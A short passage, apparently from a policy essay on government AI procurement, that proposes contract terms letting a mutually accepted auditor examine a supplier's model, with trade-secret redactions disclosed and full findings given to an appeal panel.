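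Some of the assessors' terms are worth copying into an ordinary contract. The agency could require the supplier to let an auditor acceptable to both sides examine the model on the supplier's premises in a disputed case. The supplier could redact trade secrets from the published findings, but the auditor could state what the supplier had refused or removed and how that affected the conclusions. The appeal panel, or another public body bound to secrecy, would receive the full version. A small agency has little chance of getting a large model company to agree to this for one contract, but GSA might succeed.
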